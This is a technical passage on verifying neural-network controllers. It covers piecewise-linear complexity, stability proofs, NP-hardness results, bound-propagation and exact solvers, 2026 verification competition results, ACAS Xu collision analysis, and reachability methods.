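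### Counting the linear pieces

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so one could try to run the linear analysis on each piece separately. The modified controller has only two pieces. In larger networks, the number of pieces depends mainly on how many inputs and layers the network has.

Take one layer of ReLUs with two inputs. Each neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of inputs. The n-th line crosses the earlier ones in at most n − 1 points, which divide it into n segments, and each segment cuts one existing region in two. Fifty neurons therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,276 regions, and the network is linear on each. With d inputs the lines become flat surfaces of dimension d − 1, and the largest possible number of regions for n neurons is

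$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}.$$

A network with 50 neurons that takes the twelve state variables of a quadrotor as inputs can have about 1.7 × 10¹¹ linear pieces. If checking one piece takes a millisecond, checking them all takes about five and a half years, compared with 1.3 seconds for a two-input network of the same size.

Further layers multiply the count, because the second layer can cut every region of the first again. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound proportional to $n^{Ld}$ on the number of pieces for a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth even when there is only one input. For example, the function $t(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0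 to 1. Feeding its output into a copy of itself doubles the number of rises and falls. Ten copies in a row, with 20 neurons in all, make a zigzag of 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 neurons with one input can make at most 21.

Everything in the previous section applies to a network of any size if all its units are linear, because its weight matrices multiply into one. With three matrices, for example: $W_3(W_2(W_1x))=(W_3W_2W_1)x$. A network with twelve inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and four outputs has about a million weights, but if its units are linear, it is equivalent to a linear law with 48 gains (plus a constant, if it has biases).

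| Network | Parameters | Linear pieces, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 12 inputs, two layers of 1,000 linear units, 4 outputs | 1,018,004 | 1 |
| 2 inputs, one layer of 50 ReLUs, 1 output | 201 | 1,276 |
| 2 inputs, one layer of 150 ReLUs, 1 output | 601 | 11,326 |
| 2 inputs, three layers of 50 ReLUs, 1 output | 5,301 | 2.1 × 10⁹ |
| 12 inputs, one layer of 50 ReLUs, 4 outputs | 854 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |

The parameter count is only a rough guide to difficulty. It is useful because large networks usually have many inputs and many nonlinear layers, which make the analysis hard. The piece counts are upper limits, and a trained network may have far fewer pieces. Even with few pieces, checking each one separately would not prove the loop stable, because a loop can be stable on every piece and still become unstable by switching between them.

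### One bound for the whole network

Another approach is to bound the network as a whole instead of analyzing each piece. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the corresponding change in its input. If a controller consists of the pendulum's linear law plus a network correction δ(θ), repeating the small-gain calculation from the previous section shows that the loop is stable if |δ(θ)| ≤ c|θ| for some constant c < 0.75. A correction that is zero at upright and has a Lipschitz constant below 0.75 meets this condition. The controller is then near-linear in the sense of the first section, and its stability proof is three lines long.

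It is hard to find a good value for the Lipschitz constant. A method that needs little computation finds the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, then multiplies these factors. The earlier example, $h(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, is the absolute value of x and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1) can each stretch a signal by √2, so the product is 2. Applying h several times in a row gives the same function as applying it once, but the product doubles with each added copy.

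Suppose the correction is 0.05|θ|, one-fifteenth of what the loop can tolerate. If it is written with three copies of h, the product bound is 0.4 and the proof succeeds. With four copies, the bound is 0.8 and the proof fails, and with ten it is 51, even though the loop is the same in every case. The product bound assumes that each layer receives the signal it stretches most, which is rarely true of every layer at once in a deep network.

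### The network as a disturbance

Quadratic constraints keep more detail, because they describe each neuron separately. Let s be the input of a ReLU and z its output. The output always lies between 0 and s, so

$$z\,(s-z)\ge0 .$$

A neuron that uses the hyperbolic tangent obeys the same inequality. The engineer then looks for a Lyapunov function $V=x^{\mathsf T}Px$ and a non-negative weight $\mu_i$ for each neuron such that

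$$\dot V+\sum_i\mu_i\,z_i(s_i-z_i)<0$$

for all values of x and z that are not all zero. Every term in the sum is at least zero when the neurons behave as they should, so $\dot V$ must be negative. For a linear plant, the condition is a linear matrix inequality in P and the weights, and a solver can handle it like those in the previous section.

This method treats the network as a disturbance. The proof must hold for all values $z_i$ that the inequalities allow, including combinations the real network never produces. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) point out this drawback in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, noting that an inexact model allows several outputs for the same input and that V must decrease along every trajectory the model allows.

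The pendulum shows how badly this can go. With $v=\theta+0.5\,\omega$, its linear law can be written as a network of two neurons,

$$u=-\mathrm{ReLU}(v)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-v),$$

which equals −v in every state. The previous section proved this controller stable from every starting angle. Under the quadratic constraints, however, the first neuron may output any fraction of v between 0 and 1, and the second any such fraction of −v. The model therefore admits every command from 0 to −2v. One of these is zero at all times, which leaves the motor idle and lets the rod fall. No Lyapunov function can decrease for a falling rod, so the method can't prove anything about a controller that is known to be safe.

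The same happens with any plain feedforward network that stabilises an unstable plant, if the constraints cover all states and treat each neuron separately. These constraints always allow the case where no neuron responds to its input.

Restricting the proof to a region near the target sometimes helps. If the input of a hyperbolic-tangent neuron stays between −1 and 1, its output is at least 76 per cent of its input, and the idle case disappears. If the input ranges up to 5, the guaranteed share falls to 20 per cent. In a deep network, the ranges for later layers come from the bounds on earlier ones, so they tend to be wide. A smaller region doesn't help with the two-neuron pendulum controller, because the controller's kinks run through the target, so both neurons switch in every region around it, however small.

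A more precise description does help. The output of a ReLU is the only number that satisfies

$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge s,\qquad z\,(z-s)=0 .$$

Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, used these conditions to search for polynomial Lyapunov functions and found proofs for examples with up to 50 state variables, several hundred neurons and up to 30 layers. These are respectable sizes for a controller, but when the search fails, the loop may still be stable, and proving it may require a larger search.

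The computation needed for the search rises quickly with its precision. The example by Detailleur and colleagues has two state variables and a network with two hidden layers of five neurons each, plus two neurons that clip the command, trained on 62,500 samples from a conventional optimising controller. They proved that the loop is stable near its target. The region they could guarantee was smaller than the region where the original controller works, though it included some states outside that region. Their conditions involve 30 variables, which are the states, neurons and commands at two successive steps. By Korda's formula, a general polynomial of degree six in 30 variables requires a matrix with 5,456 rows, so Detailleur and colleagues kept only some of the terms. For a network the size of the drone-racing policy, with 24 inputs, 192 neurons and four outputs, the same calculation gives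 about 14 million rows.

### How hard the exact questions are

Complexity theory gives reason to doubt that anyone will find an exact method that is fast in the worst case. A yes-or-no problem is in the class *NP* if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in *polynomial time*, meaning a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. The standard example of an NP-complete problem is 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists, though this is unproven.

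Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange repaired gaps in the original proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). The problem is to decide whether a network with rational weights has an input that satisfies a given set of linear inequalities and produces an output that satisfies another. In a safety check, the output inequalities describe the forbidden commands, so the network is unsafe if such an input exists.

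The evidence for a "yes" is a list of which neurons are on. Once these are fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a suitable input in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues had proposed the input itself as evidence, but hadn't shown that an input with a manageable number of digits always exists. The problem is also NP-hard, because ReLUs can imitate "and", "or" and "not", so a network can encode any 3SAT problem. Sälzer and Lange show that it stays NP-hard for networks with only one hidden layer and one output. They separately show the same for networks whose weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

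Both results assume that the number of ReLUs can grow without limit. For any fixed number, the problem can be solved in polynomial time because the number of on-off patterns to try is also fixed. But 50 ReLUs already have about 10¹⁵ patterns. An earlier version of the work, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), concludes that researchers are unlikely to find practically relevant classes of network that can be checked in polynomial time.

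Froese and colleagues study networks with few inputs or layers. They assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture slightly stronger than the belief that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. If it holds, working through the linear pieces one by one is essentially the best possible general method. The exponent in the running time has to grow with the number of inputs when the depth is fixed, and with the depth when the number of inputs is fixed. They also report that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard with one hidden layer, and that even approximating it within a constant factor is NP-hard with two or more. A fast, general fix for the product bound is therefore unlikely.

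These results concern the network alone. For the closed loop, Detailleur and colleagues repeat a common summary: deciding stability is NP-hard in general even if the network has a single neuron. The theorem behind it is narrower. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1997), in *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems*, consider loops of the form

$$x_{k+1}=\bigl(A_0+\nu(c^{\mathsf T}x_k)\,A_1\bigr)x_k ,$$

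where ν is a fixed function that levels off at different values on the two sides, such as a sigmoid or a simple switch. The neuron's output multiplies the state here, whereas a network controller normally adds a command to a linear plant. The proof also doesn't cover the ReLU, which never levels off for large inputs.

The hardness result covers a familiar kind of controller, one that uses different gains on either side of a threshold. The loop switches between two matrices, and the proof encodes 3SAT in the order in which the loop applies them. If the 3SAT conditions can all be satisfied, some order makes the state grow. The resulting loops are large. For example, a 3SAT problem with ten variables and forty conditions becomes a loop with 463 state variables.

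Korda's paper contains a stronger negative result. For a linear plant with a ReLU controller,

$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+B\,\psi(x_k),$$

with rational numbers throughout, it is *undecidable* whether every starting state converges to the target. This means that no program can answer the question correctly for all such loops, however long it runs. The proof builds on an older theorem about linear systems whose states are clipped at every step. In the construction A is zero, so the network makes up the entire dynamics and there is no separate plant left to speak of. One consequence is that nobody can calculate in advance how large a search for a Lyapunov function has to be before its failure proves that the loop is unstable.

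The problem is undecidable only when time is unbounded. Over N steps, a linear plant with a ReLU controller is equivalent to a single ReLU network about N times as deep, so a bounded check is in NP by Sälzer and Lange's result. That network can still be very large, since fifty steps with the racing network's 192 neurons make 9,600 neurons.

### Hard problems in linear control

Linear control has NP-hard problems as well. When masses and frictions are uncertain, for example, each entry of a loop's matrix may lie anywhere in its own interval. Nemirovskii showed in 1993 that deciding whether all the resulting loops are stable is NP-hard. The problem remains NP-hard when only the entries in one row and one column vary. In the previous section, each uncertain quantity doubled the number of extreme loops to check, and these results suggest that no general method avoids such growth entirely. Computing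 the structured singular value exactly is NP-hard for similar reasons.

Designing a linear controller can be hard too. If the controller measures the full state, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether stabilising gains exist. The complexity of this decision was open for decades for controllers that measure only some combinations of the state and apply fixed gains to them. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity of Output Feedback Stabilization*, prove that it is NP-hard, even with a single measured quantity and modest whole numbers in the matrices. They say that ChatGPT 5.6 produced the first version of the proof, which was long and hard to verify, and that they then worked with it to simplify the argument. *Static output-feedback stabilization is NP-hard* (2026), from the same month, announces the same result in its title. Both papers concern finding the gains, while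 checking gains already chosen is still an eigenvalue calculation.

The main difference is that the basic check for a ReLU network is hard even when the plant is known exactly. For a linear controller, that check is easy, and the difficulty comes from the number of uncertain quantities, which engineers can often keep to a handful.

Worst-case results are also a poor guide to how hard any particular controller is to verify. Programs routinely solve large NP-hard problems in scheduling and logistics, because the cases that arise in practice are seldom the ones constructed in hardness proofs. Flight controllers, for example, are not trained to encode 3SAT. Korda's successful examples show that some loops of useful size have short proofs, although the general problem is undecidable. The theorems rule out a method that is fast and always gives an answer, so anyone verifying a network has to accept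 that a sound program will sometimes run out of time or return "unknown".

### Writing down what a runway looks like

Networks that work from camera images are hard to verify because their permitted inputs are hard to define, and a faster computer would not solve this problem. Every method described so far starts from a set of permitted inputs. In the tutorial by Li and colleagues, for instance, this set is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. For a network that steers an aircraft towards a runway, the set should contain every camera image that shows a runway, and nobody knows how to write that set down.

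Even at 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of grey, there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible images, too many to list. Some show a runway in rain, at dusk, with worn paint or partly hidden by a wing, but most show nothing recognizable. No known formula in the pixel values separates the runway images from the rest.

Verification studies often use a box around one photograph because it is easy to write down. If each pixel may vary by three levels, the box covers a little sensor noise but hardly any other change in what a camera records. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel can change a point on the edge of a white stripe from dark asphalt to bright paint. That is a change of perhaps 150 levels, far outside the box. A larger box soon includes pictures of other things. The smallest box that contains both a very dark and a very bright photograph of a runway contains almost every possible image, including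 those of a car park or a lake.

The required output is just as hard to specify. The right steering command depends on the aircraft's position relative to the runway, which is not explicit in the pixel values. To show that the network's output is correct for every image in the set, an engineer would need the true position for each one.

To define which images show a runway, describing the scene is more promising than training a second network to decide, because someone would have to show that the second network is right. The aircraft's position, its orientation and the brightness of the light are a few numbers with known ranges, and a model of the camera turns them into pixels. A proof can then cover every image that the camera model produces, but if the model contains only dry runways, the proof does not apply to a landing in the rain.

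## Checking the network on its own

If a controller's inputs are a few physical quantities with known ranges, a program can check the network separately from the plant. The engineer specifies a box of permitted inputs and an inequality that the outputs must satisfy. The program can treat a linear inequality as one more layer of the network, so the task always has the same form:

$$F(x)>0\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in the box.}$$

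With the rod at rest, the faulty pendulum controller from the previous section gives the command $u=-\theta+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta-0.5)$. The motor should push back against a positive lean, so the command should be negative. Suppose the engineer wants to prove that it is negative for every lean between 0.1 and 0.7 radians. The claim is true, since the command never rises above −0.1 on this range.

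### Intervals and lines

*Interval propagation* starts with the box and bounds the output of each operation in turn. Here θ − 0.5 lies between −0.4 and 0.2, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.2, and three times that output lies between 0 and 0.6. Adding −θ, which is at most −0.1, gives an upper bound of 0.5 on the command, so the program can't confirm the claim. The bound is loose because the neuron's output is largest at a lean of 0.7 and −θ is largest at a lean of 0.1, but interval propagation adds the two maximums as if the rod could be at both angles at once. For the same reason, it gave the range 0 to 2 for $h(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ in the first section, although h never exceeds 1. The method is very fast, but each layer of a deep network starts from the loose bounds of the previous layer.

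*Linear relaxation* keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. If a neuron's input s ranges from a negative number a to a positive number b, two lines enclose its output:

$$\alpha s\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(s)\;\le\;\frac{b\,(s-a)}{b-a},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1 .$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. For h with x between −1 and 1, the upper lines of the two neurons are 0.5x + 0.5 and −0.5x + 0.5. When these are added, the x terms cancel, leaving an upper bound of 1. With α = 0, the lower lines give a lower bound of 0. The resulting range, 0 to 1, is exact, and the program gets it without splitting anything. For the pendulum controller, the neuron's upper line is (θ − 0.1)/3, so the command is at most −θ + θ − 0.1 = −0.1, which proves the claim.

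The CROWN method extends the calculation to many layers by working backwards from the output. It replaces the neurons of the last hidden layer with lines, then those of the layer before, until a single linear function of the inputs remains. To bound the output from above, it uses a neuron's upper line where the neuron's weight is positive and its lower line where the weight is negative. The extremes of the resulting function over a box of inputs are easy to find, because each input takes one of its two limits depending on the sign of its coefficient.

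### Adjustable slopes and splitting

The program α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues describe in their tutorial, improves on these bounds with two kinds of adjustable number. The α in its name is the slope of the lower line. A common rule sets α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the line and the ReLU, but a value in between can be much better. Take the building block of the previous section's zigzag, $t(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$, for x between 0 and 1. Its first neuron is on throughout, and its second enters with a negative weight, so

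$$t(x)\le 2x-4\alpha(x-0.5).$$

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side reaches 2, but with α = 0.5 it equals 1 everywhere, which is the true maximum of t. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can stop searching for a better slope at any time and remain sound.

A neuron whose input keeps the same sign over the whole box is linear there, and its bounds are exact. The error comes from *undecided neurons*, whose input can take either sign. Researchers call them "unstable neurons", but the term is unrelated to the stability of a control loop. The gap between a neuron's output and its upper line is widest at zero input, where it is 0.5 for an input between −1 and 1, but only 0.005 for an input between −0.01 and 0.01. Small boxes are therefore easier to analyze. They also leave fewer neurons undecided, and each undecided neuron can double the number of cases in an exact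 analysis.

When the bounds are too loose, the program splits an undecided neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case, and the neuron is linear in each. Consider $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-x_1$, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the claim that $f$ stays below 1.5. The upper line gives a bound of 2, which isn't enough. With the neuron off, $f$ is $-x_1$, and with the neuron on, $f$ is $x_2$. Neither exceeds 1, so the two cases prove the claim.

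Each case comes with a condition, such as $x_1+x_2\ge0$ when the neuron is on. A bound that ignores the condition can be worse than one computed without splitting. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ is never negative, but in the "on" case the program replaces it with $x_1+x_2$, which falls to −2 at a corner of the box where the neuron is off. The program can use the condition by subtracting $\beta(x_1+x_2)$, with β ≥ 0, before it computes the minimum. Within the "on" case the subtracted amount is never negative, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the bound rises from −2 to 0.

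*Branch and bound* repeats these steps. The program bounds F over the whole box, splits the problem if the bound is inconclusive, discards the parts it has proved and continues with the others. According to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once. Programs can also split the input box. For a network with five inputs, halving the range of every input gives 32 smaller boxes. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving all of their ranges would give a number of boxes with 925 digits. Programs that check image networks therefore split neurons instead.

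### Exact encodings

*Mixed-integer programming* describes each neuron exactly, in a form that general-purpose solvers accept. In the encoding that Tran and Xiang present, a neuron with input s and output z gets an extra variable d, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

$$z\ge s,\qquad z\ge0,\qquad z\le s+Md,\qquad z\le M(1-d).$$

M is a constant at least as large as the maximum absolute value of s. Setting d to 0 forces z = s, and setting it to 1 forces z = 0. The solver searches the box for an input that violates the claim. If none exists, the claim holds.

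Solvers usually begin by letting d take any value between 0 and 1. For an input between −1 and 1 and M = 1, the inequalities then reduce to z ≤ 0.5s + 0.5, the same upper line as before. With M = 100, they give the looser bound z ≤ 0.5s + 50. Exact solvers therefore also benefit from tight bounds on each neuron. α,β-CROWN combines the two approaches for smaller networks, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

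*Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solvers combine logical case distinctions with arithmetic. With a direct encoding, they may have to try every on-off pattern of the neurons as a separate case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these cases by letting the solver break the ReLU rule temporarily. Suppose we ask whether h can reach 0.5 for some input between 0 and 1. The program starts with every quantity at zero and raises the output to 0.5. The first neuron must now output 0.5, but its input is still zero. The program repairs this by raising the neuron's input to 0.5, which requires raising the network's input to 0.5 as well. The second neuron's input falls to −0.5 and its output stays at zero, so the ReLU rule holds for both neurons. The program has found that an input of 0.5 works, without splitting any neuron into separate on and off cases. It splits a neuron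 only after repairing it five times.

Katz and colleagues tested their program, Reluplex, and several general solvers on eight simple questions about aircraft networks with 300 neurons each, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The optimisation solver Gurobi answered three, and none of the general SMT solvers answered more than two. Like most such programs, Reluplex rounds numbers as it calculates, so its verdicts aren't guaranteed to be correct even though its method is exact.

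Branch and bound and the exact encodings are complete in principle for ReLU networks, but they can all run out of time because the problem is NP-complete.

### What the programs can handle

Thirteen programs took part in the 2026 competition. Each task consists of a network, a set of inputs, a claim about the outputs and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 tasks (94 per cent), proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Almost a third of the tasks involve small networks that classify sentences. It settled all of these, and its share of the remaining tasks is 91 per cent. The people who propose the tasks choose the networks, claims and time limits, so the percentages are better for comparing programs than for predicting success on a new controller.

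| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Region covered by one task | Time limit | Proved / refuted / open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety functions for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | the whole bounded state space | about 90 s on average | 6 / 6 / 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | a range of encounters | 116 s | 139 / 47 / 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | a box around variants of one sentence | 20 s | 418 / 662 / 0 |
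| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | one picture with tiny changes | 100 s | 123 / 0 / 77 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | one picture with small changes | 100 s | 127 / 33 / 40 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | one photograph with some or all pixels changed | 20 min on average | 18 / 0 / 0 |

Each proof in the last row, including those for networks with 138 million parameters, covers only one photograph and small variations of it. In the transformer tasks, each colour value may change by up to 1/255 of its range in either direction, so one proof covers about one part in $10^{6468}$ of all possible inputs. Most of the remaining inputs are only noise, but even proofs for ten thousand photographs don't cover a new one from the camera.

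Such proofs also fail for many individual pictures. Ladner and colleagues include a network for small colour pictures that was trained to be provably robust. It classifies 83.5 per cent of the test pictures correctly. For 66 per cent of them, α,β-CROWN could prove within 1,000 seconds per picture that the answer stays correct under changes of up to 2/255.

The tasks in the first row of the table are closer to what a control engineer needs. They cover every state in a bounded region, and the network being checked includes the plant model, the controller, and a function meant to prove safety. These networks are tens of thousands of times smaller than VGG-16 and have at most six inputs.

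The competition also recorded wrong verdicts. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can refute a false claim of proof only if another program finds a counterexample. A correct verdict earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Eight of the thirteen programs had at least one result marked incorrect, counting those where the counterexample was missing. α,β-CROWN had one, and NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

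An unsound program can also go undetected. SobolBox only samples the network and searches near its extreme outputs. According to its own description, its "holds" verdicts are unsound, but the competition credited it with 204 of them. ACT claimed that all 200 properties of the vision transformers hold, while no other program proved more than 123. ACT received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. The benchmark's designers had removed most tasks with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound programs. ACT had ten results marked incorrect on other benchmarks.

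Vibecheck, which a two-person team built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second. It settled 3,108 tasks, and none of its results were marked incorrect. For assurance, this record is weaker evidence than a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

### ACAS Xu

The collision-avoidance networks in the table have been the standard test for verification programs since 2017. ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft on turns to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its designers calculated the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Because certified aircraft hardware has limited memory, researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the lookup table. Together the networks take up less than three megabytes.

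Each network has six layers of 50 ReLUs. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. The system chooses which network to use based on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, which has nine. The network scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

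Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. To obtain proofs, Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties and checked them with Reluplex. Two of these require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead, and Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks it tested. Another limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours total and ran out of time on four others.

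Thirty-five networks violated the property that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when that advisory was to turn. The property didn't describe what the engineers wanted.

Verification has become much faster since then. In 2026 three programs settled all 186 combinations of network and property within 116 seconds each, including those on which Reluplex had timed out. α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them.

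### The same networks in flight

None of the ten properties states that the aircraft avoid a collision. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) checked for collisions directly by adding a model of the two aircraft. They assumed conditions that favor the system: its sensors are perfect, its own aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

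The method rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they enter the network. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so the program only has to run the network, whatever its size. The program starts from all possible collisions, divided into 1,267,200 groups, and works backwards one second at a time to find the earlier states and advisories that lead there. If it gets back to a state where the aircraft are still out of range of each other, it has found a complete path to a collision. It then replays that path with the original networks, without rounding.

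The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, about 18.5 kilometres away, but the two still collide. At the speeds the system allows, the intruder needs at least 46 seconds to cover that distance. Even the slowest permitted aircraft flies 4,600 feet in that time, so the aircraft probably has room to get out of the way. In another encounter, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turns it back, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

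A proof that the network advises a turn doesn't show that the turn is sharp enough, that it goes in a safe direction, or that the next advisory won't reverse it. The system chooses a new advisory every second, and one of the collisions came after 159 seconds. Each advisory also helps determine which network produces the next one, so even a complete proof for each of the 45 networks would not cover a sequence of advisories.

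The same 159-second encounter shows that the fault may lie in the network's input rather than its arithmetic. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft. The physical situation hardly changed, but the network's input for the intruder's direction jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

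They also looked for conditions in which the system is safe. The program proved in 32 minutes that no collision occurs when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h), which is faster than an airliner cruises. The proof applies only to the version of the system that rounds its inputs. The original networks allowed a collision at 964 feet per second, just below this range.

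Even within the proven range, the program checks the separation only once a second. If two aircraft approach each other head-on, each flying at 1,200 feet per second, they cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that existing methods for continuous time could close this gap.

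## Checking the whole loop over a limited time

The checks on the ACAS Xu networks covered one advisory at a time, so a sequence of advisories could still end in a collision. *Reachability analysis* checks the whole loop. It starts with a set that contains every permitted starting state, computes a set that contains every state the loop can enter in the next control step, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe set, no permitted start leads to an unsafe state within that time. This is a bounded check, as defined in the first section, so it does not cover what happens after the last step.

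The set of reachable states rarely has a simple description, so programs compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains it. If the over-approximation overlaps the unsafe set, the loop may be unsafe or the over-approximation may be too loose. Each step starts from the previous step's over-approximation, so any looseness carries over to later steps and often grows.

### A loop that halves its state

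Take a plant with a single state variable x and a controller with two neurons:

$$x^+=x-0.5\,\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\bigr),$$

where $x^+$ is the state one step later. The difference in brackets equals x, so the loop halves its state at every step. From any start between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. Suppose the engineer wants to prove that x never goes beyond 2 in either direction.

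One way is to bound the network first and then the plant. For x between −1 and 1, the controller subtracts between −0.5 and 0.5. The program then subtracts this range from the range of x without tracking how the command depends on the state, so it gets a range from −1.5 to 1.5. To reach 1.5, the state would have to be 1 while the controller responds as if it were −1. The next step gives a bound of 2.25, which is past the limit, and after ten steps the bound is about 58. The program can't confirm the claim, and a better network verifier wouldn't help, since the bounds on the network are already exact.

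Linear relaxation, which the previous section used inside a network, can preserve part of this correlation. For x between −r and r, two parallel lines of slope 0.5 enclose each neuron:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=0.5x+e_1,\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=-0.5x+e_2,\qquad 0\le e_1,e_2\le 0.5r .$$

Substituting these into the loop gives $x^+=0.5x-0.5(e_1-e_2)$. The first term has magnitude at most 0.5r and the second at most 0.25r, so the enclosure shrinks to 0.75 times its previous size at each step, which is enough to prove the claim.

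If the program splits the range at zero, one neuron is on and the other is off in each half, so the result is exact. In this example, α,β-CROWN can also find the exact range without a split, because it can adjust the slopes for the upper and lower bounds separately.

| How the program bounds one step | Factor per step | Largest value of x after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Network and plant separately | 1.5 | 58 |
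| Parallel lines that keep the dependence on x | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Split at zero | 0.5 | 0.001 |

### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

A program that ignores correlations between state variables can also overestimate the set of reachable states. For example, a loop with two state variables might turn the plane by 45 degrees at each step. A square of starting states turns with it and stays the same size. If the program can store only upright boxes, at each step it has to draw a new box around the tilted one, and the new box is 1.41 times as wide. After eight steps the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. Engineers call this the wrapping effect, and oscillating systems such as pendulums and turning vehicles are prone to it.

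A *zonotope* avoids the problem for linear motion. It consists of all points

$$c+e_1g_1+e_2g_2+\dots+e_kg_k,\qquad -1\le e_i\le1,$$

where c is the centre and the $g_i$ are fixed vectors. Rotating or stretching a zonotope gives another zonotope, with no loss. Each undecided neuron adds a new term at every step, so the list grows quickly, and programs merge the smaller terms at the price of a slightly larger set. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products such as $e_1e_2$, which lets the set have curved edges.

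A *Taylor model* encloses a function by a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. For the pendulum's sine term,

$$\sin\theta=\theta-\frac{\theta^3}{6}+\text{error},$$

and the error is at most 0.0003 for leans up to half a radian and at most 0.009 up to one radian. The polynomial can include time as a variable, in which case the enclosure also covers the motion between two control steps. Bak and Tran's collision search, which checked the distance between the aircraft only once a second, lacked this.

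*Polyhedral enclosures* are closer to what network verifiers already use. To build one, a program evaluates the plant's nonlinear function on a grid and joins the points with flat pieces. It then shifts one copy of this surface up and another down, far enough that the true function is guaranteed to lie between them.

With any of these shapes, the program can also split the starting set and follow each part separately, as network verifiers do with the input box.

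### The 2026 competition

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest comparison of such methods, which covered four programs. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. CROWN-Reach combines linear relaxations of the network with Taylor models. immrax uses intervals and polytopes, and assumes that the controller responds continuously, without sampling.

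The competition has 12 benchmarks. No network has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and none has more than twelve inputs. The longest time horizon is 40 seconds. Here are the results on seven benchmarks for the three programs that model sampling:

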